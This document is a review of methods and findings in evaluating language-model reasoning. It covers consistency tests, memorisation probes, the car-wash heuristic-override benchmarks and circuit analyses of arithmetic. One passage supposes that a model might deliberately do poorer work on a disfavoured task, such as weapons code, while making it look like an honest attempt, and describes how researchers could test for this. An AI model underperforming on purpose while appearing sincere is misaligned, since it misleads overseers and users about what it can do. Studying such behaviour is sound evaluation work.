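Replacing a word with a similar one can change what a sentence implies. "My car has four wheels" implies that I own a car, but "My vehicle has four wheels" doesn't. Zhou and colleagues therefore apply 20 kinds of rewriting to a problem's logical formulas, then have a language model translate the changed formulas back into English.

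A companion paper by Zhou, Fang and Zheng (2026), also titled *LGMT*, reports results for six models on 3,091 pairs. The prompt asked the models to reason step by step and judge each conclusion true, false or unknown. The pairs came from existing logic benchmarks, so the right answers were known. The last column of the table follows from the two before it, since a model that gives the same answer twice is either right both times or wrong both times.

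| Model | Right on the original | Right on both | Different answers | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.5% | 61.0% | 20.8% | 18.2% |
| o4-mini | 69.4% | 56.2% | 22.1% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 69.9% | 55.7% | 24.7% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 52.4% | 25.4% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.3% | 56.8% | 26.8% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 72.4% | 56.7% | 29.4% | 13.9% |

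Accuracy fell by 12.6 to 16.5 points when the model had to be right on both versions. Rewriting the conclusion and renaming the symbols caused the most violations, about 33% each, while restructuring the premises caused 16%. The renaming result is the most striking because it resembles a content effect.

A low violation rate does not mean that a model is usually right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest violations, but it more often gave the same wrong answer both times than DeepSeek Reasoner, which had the most violations. A model that always answered "true" would have no violations. To catch that failure, testers need minimal pairs, where one small difference should change the answer.

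Translation can also create false violations. If the English version of a double negation loses one "not", the right answer reverses and the test counts a correct response as a violation. Even an accurate translation may be so awkward that a model misreads it, which would be a failure of comprehension rather than logic. Zhou and colleagues audited a sample of the reported violations and found few false ones.

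Forecasts need a different kind of check because the outcome isn't known yet. Their probabilities must still be consistent with each other. The chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%, and the chance of two events both happening can't exceed the chance of either one.

Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a bill will become law by June and, when asked separately, a 30% chance that it will become law by December. A bill that becomes law by June has also become law by December, so the second probability must be at least as high as the first. We can see this mistake without waiting to find out what happens to the bill. Making the forecasts coherent requires closing the 10-point gap between them, so at least one must change by 5 points or more.

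Betting at these prices would guarantee a loss. A model that pays 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bill passes by June, and sells for 30 cents a ticket worth $1 if it passes by December, starts 10 cents down. That is its total loss if the bill passes by June, because the two payouts cancel out, or if the bill never passes. If the bill passes between July and December, the model loses $1.10.

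Coherent forecasts can still be wrong. A 10% chance that a bill passes by June is consistent with a 20% chance that it passes by December, but both forecasts would be too low if bills of this kind nearly always passed by spring.

### What can look like a domain effect

Random sampling is the most basic source of false differences. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will give different answers 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Rewording the prompt would then appear to change many answers even if it had no effect. Researchers can measure this noise by resampling the original prompt. If answers differ 12% of the time between runs of the same prompt and 20% of the time between the original and a reworded version, rewording accounts for only about 8 percentage points.

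Sampling can change results substantially. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, single runs of the agent Codex with the weaker model scored between 62% and 76%. Mehta gave four models the same 200 questions ten times each, with tools for searching and retrieving documents. The models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per question, and single-run comparisons ranked them wrongly 29% of the time.

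Always choosing the highest-scoring token removes this randomness but can exaggerate small changes in probability. Suppose a new wording lowers the log-odds of the right answer from +0.1 to −0.1. The right answer's probability falls only from about 52% to 48%, yet the output switches from right to wrong every time. Changes in the probabilities can therefore be more informative than changes in the answers.

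Wrong labels are harder to detect, because they look like consistent failures by the model. Mehta found that about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong on the hardest questions were right. For example, the marking program rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". Under the original marking, three of the four models seemed to do better on these questions when their behaviour was less consistent, but this advantage disappeared with a more forgiving scoring method. Similar marking errors could make a domain full of names with several spellings look difficult.

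Ambiguous questions cause similar trouble, since a reasonable answer may differ from the one the researchers intended. Researchers can check for ambiguity by measuring agreement among human raters or by reading the model answers marked wrong. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) reworded their puzzles whenever a model gave a valid answer they had not foreseen.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues mainly studied memorisation, which can make a model look better at a domain than it is. They took 25 well-known puzzles and wrote 149 altered versions with different answers. Leading commercial models from late 2024 and early 2025 were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered puzzles, often repeating the familiar solution. Greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop, because the researchers generally tried to make the altered puzzles as trivial as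 possible.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested for memorisation by turning 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generating 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The new numbers stayed in a similar range so that the arithmetic would not become much harder. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% on the original problems to an average of 79% on the new versions, which suggests it had seen some of the originals in training. But GPT-4o scored 95% on both, and Llama 3 8B did slightly better on the new versions.

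Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasise how much accuracy varied between sets of 100 versions. For Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst of the 50 sets differed by more than 12 points. However, the standard deviation was only 3 points, while 100 independent questions at 79% accuracy would give about 4, so the variation is no larger than we would expect from the model's average error rate. It does still show that the model fails with some numbers and not with others, which a correctly executed algorithm would not do.

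A model can be less accurate in one domain than in another because the questions are harder, whatever their subject. A test's legal questions, for example, may happen to be harder than its medical ones. Comparing only questions of similar difficulty can reveal this, as Mehta's results on consistency show. Gemini 3 Pro was 45 points more accurate on questions where it took at most two different routes in ten runs than on questions where it took four or more. Among questions that were easy for most models, the difference was only 16.5 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 26-point difference disappeared among the easy questions, but the model got nearly all of them right, which left little room for a difference.

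Other models' scores are an imperfect measure of a question's difficulty, because models trained on similar text may share the same weakness. If they all fail on chemical names, adjusting for difficulty would remove the effect that researchers want to measure. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the task fixed and changing only its content.

Finally, a model may be able to do a task but refuse it or do it badly. Open refusals are easy to exclude from the results, but poor work that looks like an honest attempt is not. Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of coding tasks when the prompt says the code is for a video game, but only 40% when it says the code is for a weapon. A benchmark of weapons software would record only the 40%, which would look like a lack of skill.

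Researchers can test for this by varying the stated purpose of the work while keeping the tasks the same. A gap in performance would show that the model can do better work, though not why it falls short.

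## When an obvious cue conflicts with an unstated requirement

In February 2026, a question spread online because chatbots kept getting it wrong: "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" The answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. The question leaves that requirement unstated but gives the distance, which suggests walking because people usually walk such short distances.

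In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reported that 42 models chose walking on a single try. Over ten tries, only five models were right every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Another 33 were never right, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some models gave the right answer for reasons unrelated to where the car was. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on its first try, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than the drive. In the next ten tries it made the same argument but chose walking every time.

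A single question can't show how a model combines the two rules. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, argue that models have the relevant knowledge but often fail to use it. They and other colleagues also ran a more basic test, in which they varied the distance and the goal separately and measured how the answer changed.

### A shift or a gate

The group used seven open-weight models. It added the word "Final:" after each question and, instead of letting the model write, calculated the log-odds of the two possible answers:

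s = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

A positive score indicates a preference for walking. The group varied the distance from 10 m to 100 km in the car-wash question and in a control question about going out for coffee, where nothing requires a car. In the control, the score should start high and fall as the coffee shop gets further away.

If the need for the car gates the distance rule, distance should make no difference to the car-wash score. For some fixed number g, at every distance d:

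s_wash(d) = −g

This is a flat line below zero. If the need for the car is only one more push in a sum, the car-wash curve should have the same shape as the coffee curve but lie lower by a constant c:

s_wash(d) = s_coffee(d) − c

A model of the second kind still recommends walking to the car wash wherever its coffee score is greater than c.

| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car-wash score at 10 m | Average shift | Correlation of the curves | First tested distance where it favours driving to the car wash |
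|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 0.97 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 0.97 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 0.80 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 0.96 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 0.96 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 0.94 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 0.92 | 10 m |

In every model, the car-wash score fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee score, but was shifted towards driving. Scores for filling up at a gas station and replacing a flat tyre followed the same pattern. The need for the car clearly affects the score, but in six of the seven models it doesn't outweigh a short distance. Qwen3-32B still favours walking when the car wash is 1 km away.

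GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash in all six phrasings that the group tried, but its score still depended on distance, so it was not gating. The need for the car shifted its score by only 2.5, about a quarter of the shift in Qwen3-4B, which still gets the answer wrong. GPT-OSS-120B gets it right because it barely favours walking in the first place, so a small shift is enough to bring its score below zero. On the tyre question, where the average shift was only 0.5, it was right in only four of six phrasings. It also chose driving only once in ten tries when Wunderlich required a written reason with each answer.

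The shift is only roughly constant. For Qwen3-8B, the two curves are 8.8 apart at 10 m but 4.9 apart on average. Correlation can't detect this change in the gap, because two curves can correlate perfectly even if one is half as steep. Some models may both weaken the distance rule a little and add a push against it. The results rule out a complete gate, at least for one-word answers given without written reasoning.

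Additive weighting can still give the right answer every time if the unstated requirement shifts the score enough. Four of six models rejected carrying a large purchase home at every distance from 50 m to 50 km. When a cheaper shop could not provide the service the person needed, five of the six rejected it at every price difference up to $500. In both cases the scores still tended to follow the control curve.

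Commercial models also respond to the strength of the cue. The group's first benchmark, the Heuristic Override Benchmark, has 500 prompts in which a tempting cue, such as closeness, speed or low cost, conflicts with an unstated requirement. For 19 of its scenarios, the group wrote strong, medium and weak versions of the same cue. In the car-wash scenario, the car wash was 50 metres away in the strong version, a ten-minute walk away in the medium one and about two miles away in the weak one. Across 14 models, average accuracy was 70% with the strong cue, 76% with the medium one and 84% with the weak one. If the requirement had made the models ignore the cue, its strength would not have affected their accuracy.

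The first version of this research made stronger claims. Its project page, *Leaderboard, probes, and mitigation*, described the models' rule as independent of the goal and reported that distance counted 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal. The group calculated these ratios by replacing one phrase at a time, changing the distance to 100 km or the goal to buying a coffee, and measuring how far the score moved. The ratios depend heavily on the replacements chosen, and 100 km is an extreme one. With vaguer replacements, such as "not far from my home" for the distance, the ratios ranged from 0.5 to 18.7 across the seven models. The latest version treats them only as a qualitative ranking. The goal also shifted the score by 2 to 10 units, so it is hard to call it irrelevant.

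### Why accuracy flatters a cautious model

A model that always recommends driving would get the car-wash question right without recognizing that the car has to be there. Minimal pairs can detect this bias by removing that requirement, which changes the right answer. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk.

Call the action that the requirement demands, such as driving, the constrained action. Let p_A be how often a model chooses it when the requirement applies, and p_R how often it chooses it when the requirement is absent. Then:

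selectivity = p_A − p_R

Over-activation means choosing the constrained action when nothing requires it, so its rate is p_R. Under-activation means failing to choose that action when the requirement applies, so its rate is 1 − p_A. Selectivity is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates.

Ordinary accuracy on questions where the requirement applies is just p_A. To see what it leaves out, suppose a model responds to the requirement in a share g of scenarios. In the rest, it chooses the constrained action with probability b whether or not the requirement applies. Then:

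p_A = g + (1 − g)b

p_R = (1 − g)b

p_A − p_R = g

Ordinary accuracy is therefore p_R higher than g, the share of scenarios where the model responds to the requirement. A model that always picks the cautious option has 100% accuracy and zero selectivity.

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constrained action 100% of the time when the requirement applied and 18% of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity is 0.82. On this simple account, it responded to the requirement in 82% of scenarios and chose the constrained action in the other 18% whether or not the requirement applied (b = 0.18/0.18 = 1). When the requirement did apply, ordinary accuracy would count those choices as successes too.

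These figures come from the group's second benchmark, CORE-100, which has 100 minimal pairs. The first benchmark also had versions without the requirement, but they often changed much else, so a change in the answer might have had other causes. The two versions differed in length by about ten words on average, compared with a quarter of a word in CORE-100. Within each CORE-100 pair, the goal, the requested output and the two options stay the same. The order of the options varies between scenarios. In July 2026 the group sampled each of ten models seven times on each prompt. The human figures come from the raters who validated the pairs.

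| | Requirement applies (p_A) | Requirement removed (p_R) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 18.4% | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 19.2% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 0.65 |
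| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.41 |

Every model over-activated more often than it under-activated. Pairing also changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 comes first on ordinary accuracy but fourth among the models on selectivity, while DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second. The best models score close to the human raters, though the raters' scores are somewhat inflated because the group used the same ratings to choose which pairs to keep.

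Claude Opus 4.6's errors are consistent, so sampling it again would almost never correct one. CORE-100 has 400 prompts, four versions of each scenario, and the model answered 95% of them correctly in all seven samples. The figure would be the same if only five of the seven had to be correct.

Selectivity gives the two kinds of error equal weight, but their consequences differ. Someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car, while someone who drives there for a gift card wastes a little petrol. For everyday advice, some over-activation may be acceptable if it avoids the worse mistake, but it is still poor evidence that a model has worked out what the situation requires.

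Under-activation was concentrated in one type of requirement, which the group calls presence, where something has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash. Only 16 of the 100 scenarios involve presence, but they account for about 69% of the models' failures to choose the constrained action when they should have. GPT-5.4 chose it in 47% of presence cases and in every case of the other four types. Llama 4 Scout chose it in only 28% of presence cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in all of them.

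Requirements about capability, such as whether someone can carry a sofa, were much easier, at 92% on average. Scores were above 99% for the other three types, which concern whether some precondition holds, whether a business offers the service, and whether steps or opening hours allow the plan. Capability requirements may be easier because the word "sofa" is closely associated with a sofa's weight, whereas the need to bring the car follows only from what the person wants done to it.

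Over-activation was more evenly spread. Models chose the constrained action unnecessarily in 19% of the presence cases and in 21% to 28% of the others. GPT-5.4 missed about half of the presence requirements that applied, but it also took unnecessary precautions in almost a third of all the scenarios without a requirement. Making it more cautious overall would reduce the missed requirements but increase the unnecessary precautions.

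### Whether the question is fair

The car-wash question doesn't say where the car is. In a Hacker News discussion, one reader pointed out that the models' critics had assumed it wasn't already at the car wash. If it is there, walking makes sense.

People also miss the question fairly often. Wunderlich had 10,000 people choose between "drive" and "walk" with no further context, and 28.5% chose walking. GPT-5 did about as well, with three wrong answers in ten tries. Some of those who chose walking may not have read carefully, and others may have had a different situation in mind, but the survey doesn't show which.

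But ambiguity doesn't seem to explain everything. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user profile that included the car's model, its location and how it was parked. Correct answers rose from 0% to only 30% in 20 trials.

CORE-100 deals more thoroughly with the objection that the questions are ambiguous. Five people rated every version of every scenario, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four raters preferred one action with the requirement and at least four preferred the other action without it. No rater saw two versions of the same scenario in a single round. Two auditors also had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. An ambiguous question should fail this test, because the raters would disagree or give both versions the same answer.

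The group dropped 41 of 141 candidates. One assumed that jewellery stores don't replace watch batteries, but many do. A car-wash scenario from the first benchmark also failed, even after a rewrite. The famous car-wash question is therefore weaker evidence than the pairs that survived, 16 of which test the same kind of requirement.

The validation is limited because it used a fixed pool of 22 trained annotators, some of whom later saw revised versions of scenarios they had already rated. The annotators also chose the constrained action in 9.8% of cases where the requirement was absent, so zero isn't necessarily the right rate for a model. But Llama 4 Scout chose it four times as often in those cases, which is hard to explain by ambiguity that also affected the annotators.

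### Prompts that appear to fix the problem

Asking a model to think about the goal first can greatly improve its accuracy on the car-wash question. Jo instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, and accuracy rose from 0% to 85%. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the instructions worked in all 100 trials on Sonnet 4.6 when used alone. When they were placed inside two longer prompts of the kind a commercial product might use, they worked in none of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

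Both experiments used only a question whose correct answer is "drive", so a prompt that made the model always recommend driving would have scored 100%.

On the Heuristic Override Benchmark, telling Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions before answering raised its overall score from 51% to 58%. This score counts a question as correct only if all ten samples are right. The project page for the first version had reported a similar gain, from 70% to 79% of individual answers, as evidence that the instruction helped the model find hidden requirements. But on questions with a hidden requirement, the stricter score fell from 67% to 57%. The gain came from questions without one, where the score rose from 28% to 58%. The instruction had made the model less cautious. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of question, by 11 and 12 points.

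The improvement in GPT-5.4 did not carry over to CORE-100. There the group tested four models with three types of prompt, which asked them to think step by step, list preconditions, or break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations changed selectivity by a statistically significant amount after correction for the number of tests. In that combination, breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 4 points. Listing preconditions lowered GPT-5.4's by 4 points, but this may be due to chance.

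A fourth prompt asked the models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 did no better when the requirement applied, and it chose the constrained action unnecessarily 31 percentage points more often.

These tests used one wording of each prompt and could easily have missed small effects. For Claude Opus 4.6, the margin of error on the change in selectivity was about 6 or 7 points in either direction. Several models were already close to 100% on questions where the requirement applied, which left little room for improvement. The prompts generally didn't reduce over-activation, though there was plenty of room to do so.

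Li and colleagues had earlier reported that prompts to think step by step do serious harm, increasing the gap between accuracy with the requirement and accuracy without it by an average of 47 points. On CORE-100, the same kind of prompt changed over-activation by at most about 1 point in any of the four models, all of which Li and colleagues had also tested.

The difference may lie in the grading. Li and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers, while CORE-100 uses a program that identifies which option the model chose. The group later tested a judge whose notes still contained the original requirement after an edit had removed it from the question. This judge agreed with the program on only 25 of 120 answers to the edited questions, but on all 120 when given neutral instructions. A judge whose notes still call for "drive" may mark a correct "walk" as wrong, which would make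 a prompt look harmful.

### Having the information and using it

Failure on these questions doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant information. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of two models to predict whether a prompt contained the requirement. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. They then copied a model's internal state from a run where the prompt stated the requirement explicitly into its run on the original prompt.

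Copying the state raised the log-odds of the right answer by 6.4 in Qwen3-14B, which multiplies the odds by about 600. On prompts without the requirement, it lowered them by only 0.8. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect on either kind of prompt. The Qwen3-14B result suggests that the model can use the information when it is present in the right form. The GPT-OSS-20B result is harder to interpret, because the researchers copied the state at only one layer and the model may use the information elsewhere.

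The classifier's accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the versions with and without the requirement differed in wording as much as those in the first benchmark did, the classifier might have learned to recognise the wording rather than the requirement. CORE-100 would make a better test because its pairs are more closely matched.

Two other benchmarks show that models also have trouble with unstated requirements in problems that don't involve cars, though neither benchmark uses minimal pairs. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 brainteasers in 20 categories. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3%. The models averaged 40% on one of the two hardest categories, which involved unstated physical requirements, such as having to sail a boat to the dock that will repair it. That category has only five questions, however, and the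 benchmark has no formal human baseline.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, padded with numbers that suggest a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the problem and rejected the plan on 55% of the items, and GPT-5.5 did so on 45%. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but went ahead anyway on 44% of the items, so a model can notice a conflict without changing its answer. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers chose items that had already tripped up a model. Every request was also impossible, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%.

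None of these tests include the strongest models of late 2026. Real Python lists release dates of 9 November for Claude Fable 5.2 and 10 November for Gemini 4 Carbon, about four months after the group collected its CORE-100 results. GPT-6.2 Astra is not among the ten models either. These newer models may well answer the car-wash question correctly, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but only paired questions could show whether they respond to the requirement or just favour the cautious option.

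## How partial rules combine inside the network

In the car-wash experiments, the need for the car and the short distance moved the same score in opposite directions, but the score doesn't show which parts of the network caused either effect. Researchers can look for those parts in any model whose weights are public. Most have studied arithmetic, where each problem has one right answer and the schoolbook method is an obvious alternative to heuristics.

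### Finding the parts that cause an answer

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes an activation, a number that is high when the input fits a certain pattern. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to a running total, which the network's last step uses to calculate the token scores.

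A neuron may be active whenever the model gets an answer right and still have no effect on that answer. Activation patching tests for an effect by changing the activation and measuring what happens to the output. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used it on four open models, chiefly Meta's Llama 3 8B. They gave the model "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activation with its value from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the component matters, 158 should become less probable and 38 more probable. They averaged the two relative changes:

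effect = ½ × [(P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158)]

Here P is a probability before the replacement and P* is the probability after it. A replacement that doubles the probability of 38 and halves that of 158 has an effect of 1.

The components with large effects form a candidate circuit, a small part of the network that may be enough for the task. To test it, researchers replace the activation of everything outside the circuit with its average over many problems, which removes information about the current one. They then calculate the circuit's faithfulness:

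faithfulness = (circuit − none) / (all − none)

Each term is the right answer's score divided by the highest score of any token, measured with only the circuit intact, with nothing intact, or with the whole network intact. The circuit in Llama 3 8B had an average faithfulness of 0.96. A right answer that scores slightly below a wrong one still gets nearly full credit, so 0.96 doesn't mean 96% accuracy.

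Researchers can also read a neuron's effect directly by running its fixed list of numbers through only the network's last step and seeing which tokens' scores go up. This method, called the logit lens, works best for neurons near the end of the network, because later layers may transform what an earlier neuron adds.

### A bag of heuristics

In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to do this. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules about the numbers or the result. The table gives some examples.

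| Operation | When the neuron responds | Numbers it promotes most |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The result is between 240 and 270 | 254, 255, 253, 256 |
| Addition | The result has a 6 in the tens place | 164, 163, 464, 363 |
| Subtraction | The result is divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576 |
| Subtraction | The two numbers are equal | 0 |
| Addition | The numbers being added are small | 922, 169, 322, 258 |

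The numbers in the last row are unrelated to the answer. Neurons of this kind seem to pass information about the inputs to later layers instead of promoting an answer themselves.

For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180. To see how such rules could add up to an exact answer, suppose two more apply, one for numbers that end in 8 and one for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Each rule adds 6 to the score of every number from 0 to 999 that fits it. Only 158 fits all three, so it scores 18. Another 44 numbers, including 168 and 188, fit two rules and score 12, and the rest score 6 or 0. When these scores are converted to probabilities, 158 gets 90%. If each rule added only 4, 158 would still come first, but its probability would be 52%. Without the remainder rule, 158 would tie with 168 and 178.

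The real circuit has many more rules. Each has a small effect, and most could not identify the answer alone. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

Switching off all the neurons that implement a given rule shows that the rule affects the answer. On problems that fit the rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Other rules still favoured the right answer, which is partly why accuracy did not collapse.

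A bag of heuristics could fail because too few rules apply to a problem, or because the rules that apply don't promote the right answer strongly enough. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, slightly more heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain the errors. But together, those neurons raised the right answer's score less than the neurons that applied to the other problems did. Some may not have responded to problems that fit their rules, and others may have promoted the right answer only weakly.

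But the difference was small, and the test measured only support for the right answer. Whether the model answers 158 depends on that number's lead over the next-best one. Neurons that strongly promote a wrong answer could therefore cause an error even when the right answer gets its usual support.

### Comparing quantities with units

It is hard to isolate a conflict between two rules when so many are active. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with two obvious heuristics. For the question of whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger, a number rule gives 110 cm because 110 is more than 1.2, while a unit rule gives 1.2 m because a metre is longer than a centimetre.

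The correct rule takes account of the sizes of both differences:

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

r₁ and r₂ are the numbers, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the units, and the logarithms are base 10. A positive margin means the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute +1.96 and the units contribute −2, so the margin is −0.04 and 1.2 m is larger.

A model that considered only which number is larger and which unit is larger could not reliably compare lengths such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Suppose the number rule adds 1.5 to the log-odds that the first length is longer and the unit rule subtracts 1. The total is +0.5, so the model gives the wrong answer, 110 cm, a probability of 62%. A unit rule strong enough to correct this error would also make the model wrongly choose 1.2 m over 130 cm. Both rules contribute the same amounts in the two comparisons, so no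 fixed pair of weights gets both right.

Sasaki and colleagues tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All were less accurate when the two quantities were close. In one test, accuracy was 100% when the larger quantity was 10 to 100 times the smaller, but 75% to 79% when it was less than about 1.6 times the smaller.

They then measured how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer to the other when comparing metric lengths, and tried to predict this preference from different cues. Across all comparisons, the correct margin explained 69% of the variation and the directions of the two differences explained 82%. On close comparisons, the margin explained only 2%, while the two directions explained 76%. Part of this contrast is unavoidable, because the margin hardly varies when all the quantities are close. But other simple cues, such as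 the number of digits, did far worse than the two directions.

Sasaki and colleagues also looked for these differences in the model's internal states. They identified one part of the activity that corresponded to the difference between the numbers and another to the difference between the units. They then replaced each part with activity from another comparison. The model's answer matched the prediction 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Dividing the information in other ways, such as by the full size of each quantity on a common scale, gave matches of 78% to 81%.

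This is good evidence that the model compares numbers and units separately, but weaker evidence that it combines them crudely. Sasaki and colleagues predicted the answer after each replacement by adding the exact sizes of the two differences, which is the correct rule, so an algorithm could work this way too. The errors and preferences in close comparisons are stronger evidence for heuristics, though Sasaki and colleagues accept that exact and heuristic computation may coexist in the same model.

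### Networks that learn an algorithm

Training can produce real algorithms, at least in small networks. The best-understood example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nine o'clock is 270° from the top of the dial, and five hours adds 150°. The total is 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the angle of two o'clock.

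Researchers often use a dial with 113 positions. In a typical experiment, described in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), the network trains on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and the researchers test it on the rest. At first it memorises the training pairs and fails on the others. Much later, its accuracy on the others rises sharply, a phenomenon called grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that such networks learn. The network turns each number into angles on several dials that rotate at different speeds, then uses trigonometric identities to add the angles. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps. Leaving aside the weight of each dial, the score of a candidate answer c is:

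score(c) = sum over dials of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and k is how many times a dial turns as c goes through all 113 positions. When c is the right answer, every cosine is 1. The number next to the right answer scores 0.998 on a dial with k = 1, almost a tie, but −0.10 on a dial with k = 30. Across the two dials, the scores add up to 2 for the right answer and 0.90 for its neighbour.

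This is also a sum of partial contributions, so a network isn't heuristic just because it adds contributions. The sum is an algorithm because every dial gives the right answer its highest score on every input. In a bag of heuristics, some rules may support the wrong answer or not respond.

Small networks can learn other algorithms too. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained one to add whole numbers digit by digit and verified its entire procedure, including rare cases. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that networks learn modular multiplication by converting it to addition, much as people once multiplied with tables of logarithms. Earlier analyses made the procedure look complicated because they used mathematical tools suited to addition. An apparent collection of unrelated rules may therefore turn out to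 be an algorithm when researchers describe it differently.

A network can also contain an algorithm and still give wrong answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that, before grokking, memorised answers interfere with the general algorithm already forming. The network becomes accurate on new pairs only as training removes this interference.

### Rotation and parallel paths in language models

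Language models seem to use a similar method for ordinary addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number by its size and by its positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this a generalised helix, because a line combined with a circle makes a helix.

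For 38 + 56, adding 56 moves the position on the circle of ten 6 steps, from 8 to 4, and the position on the circle of 100 56 steps, from 38 to 94. The size of the sum distinguishes 94 from 194. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers together, neurons in the middle layers build the helix for the sum, and later neurons convert it into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's internal state with a fitted helix, the helix preserved much of that state's effect on the answer. However, they could not isolate the step in which the neurons combine the two rotations, and the evidence for this method was weaker in Llama.

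GPT-J still got 19.5% of the sums wrong. Its wrong answers were exactly 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. Answers that were 10 too low, such as 84 for 38 + 56, were not significantly more common on problems that required a carry, which suggests that forgotten carries were not the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the last stage, where neurons that respond to the circle of ten promote every number with the right final digit.

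Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces a model's neurons with a more interpretable approximation and traces which of its features influence which others. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, this method revealed two parallel paths for adding 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92, the other works out from the 6 and the 9 that it ends in 5, and together they give 95.

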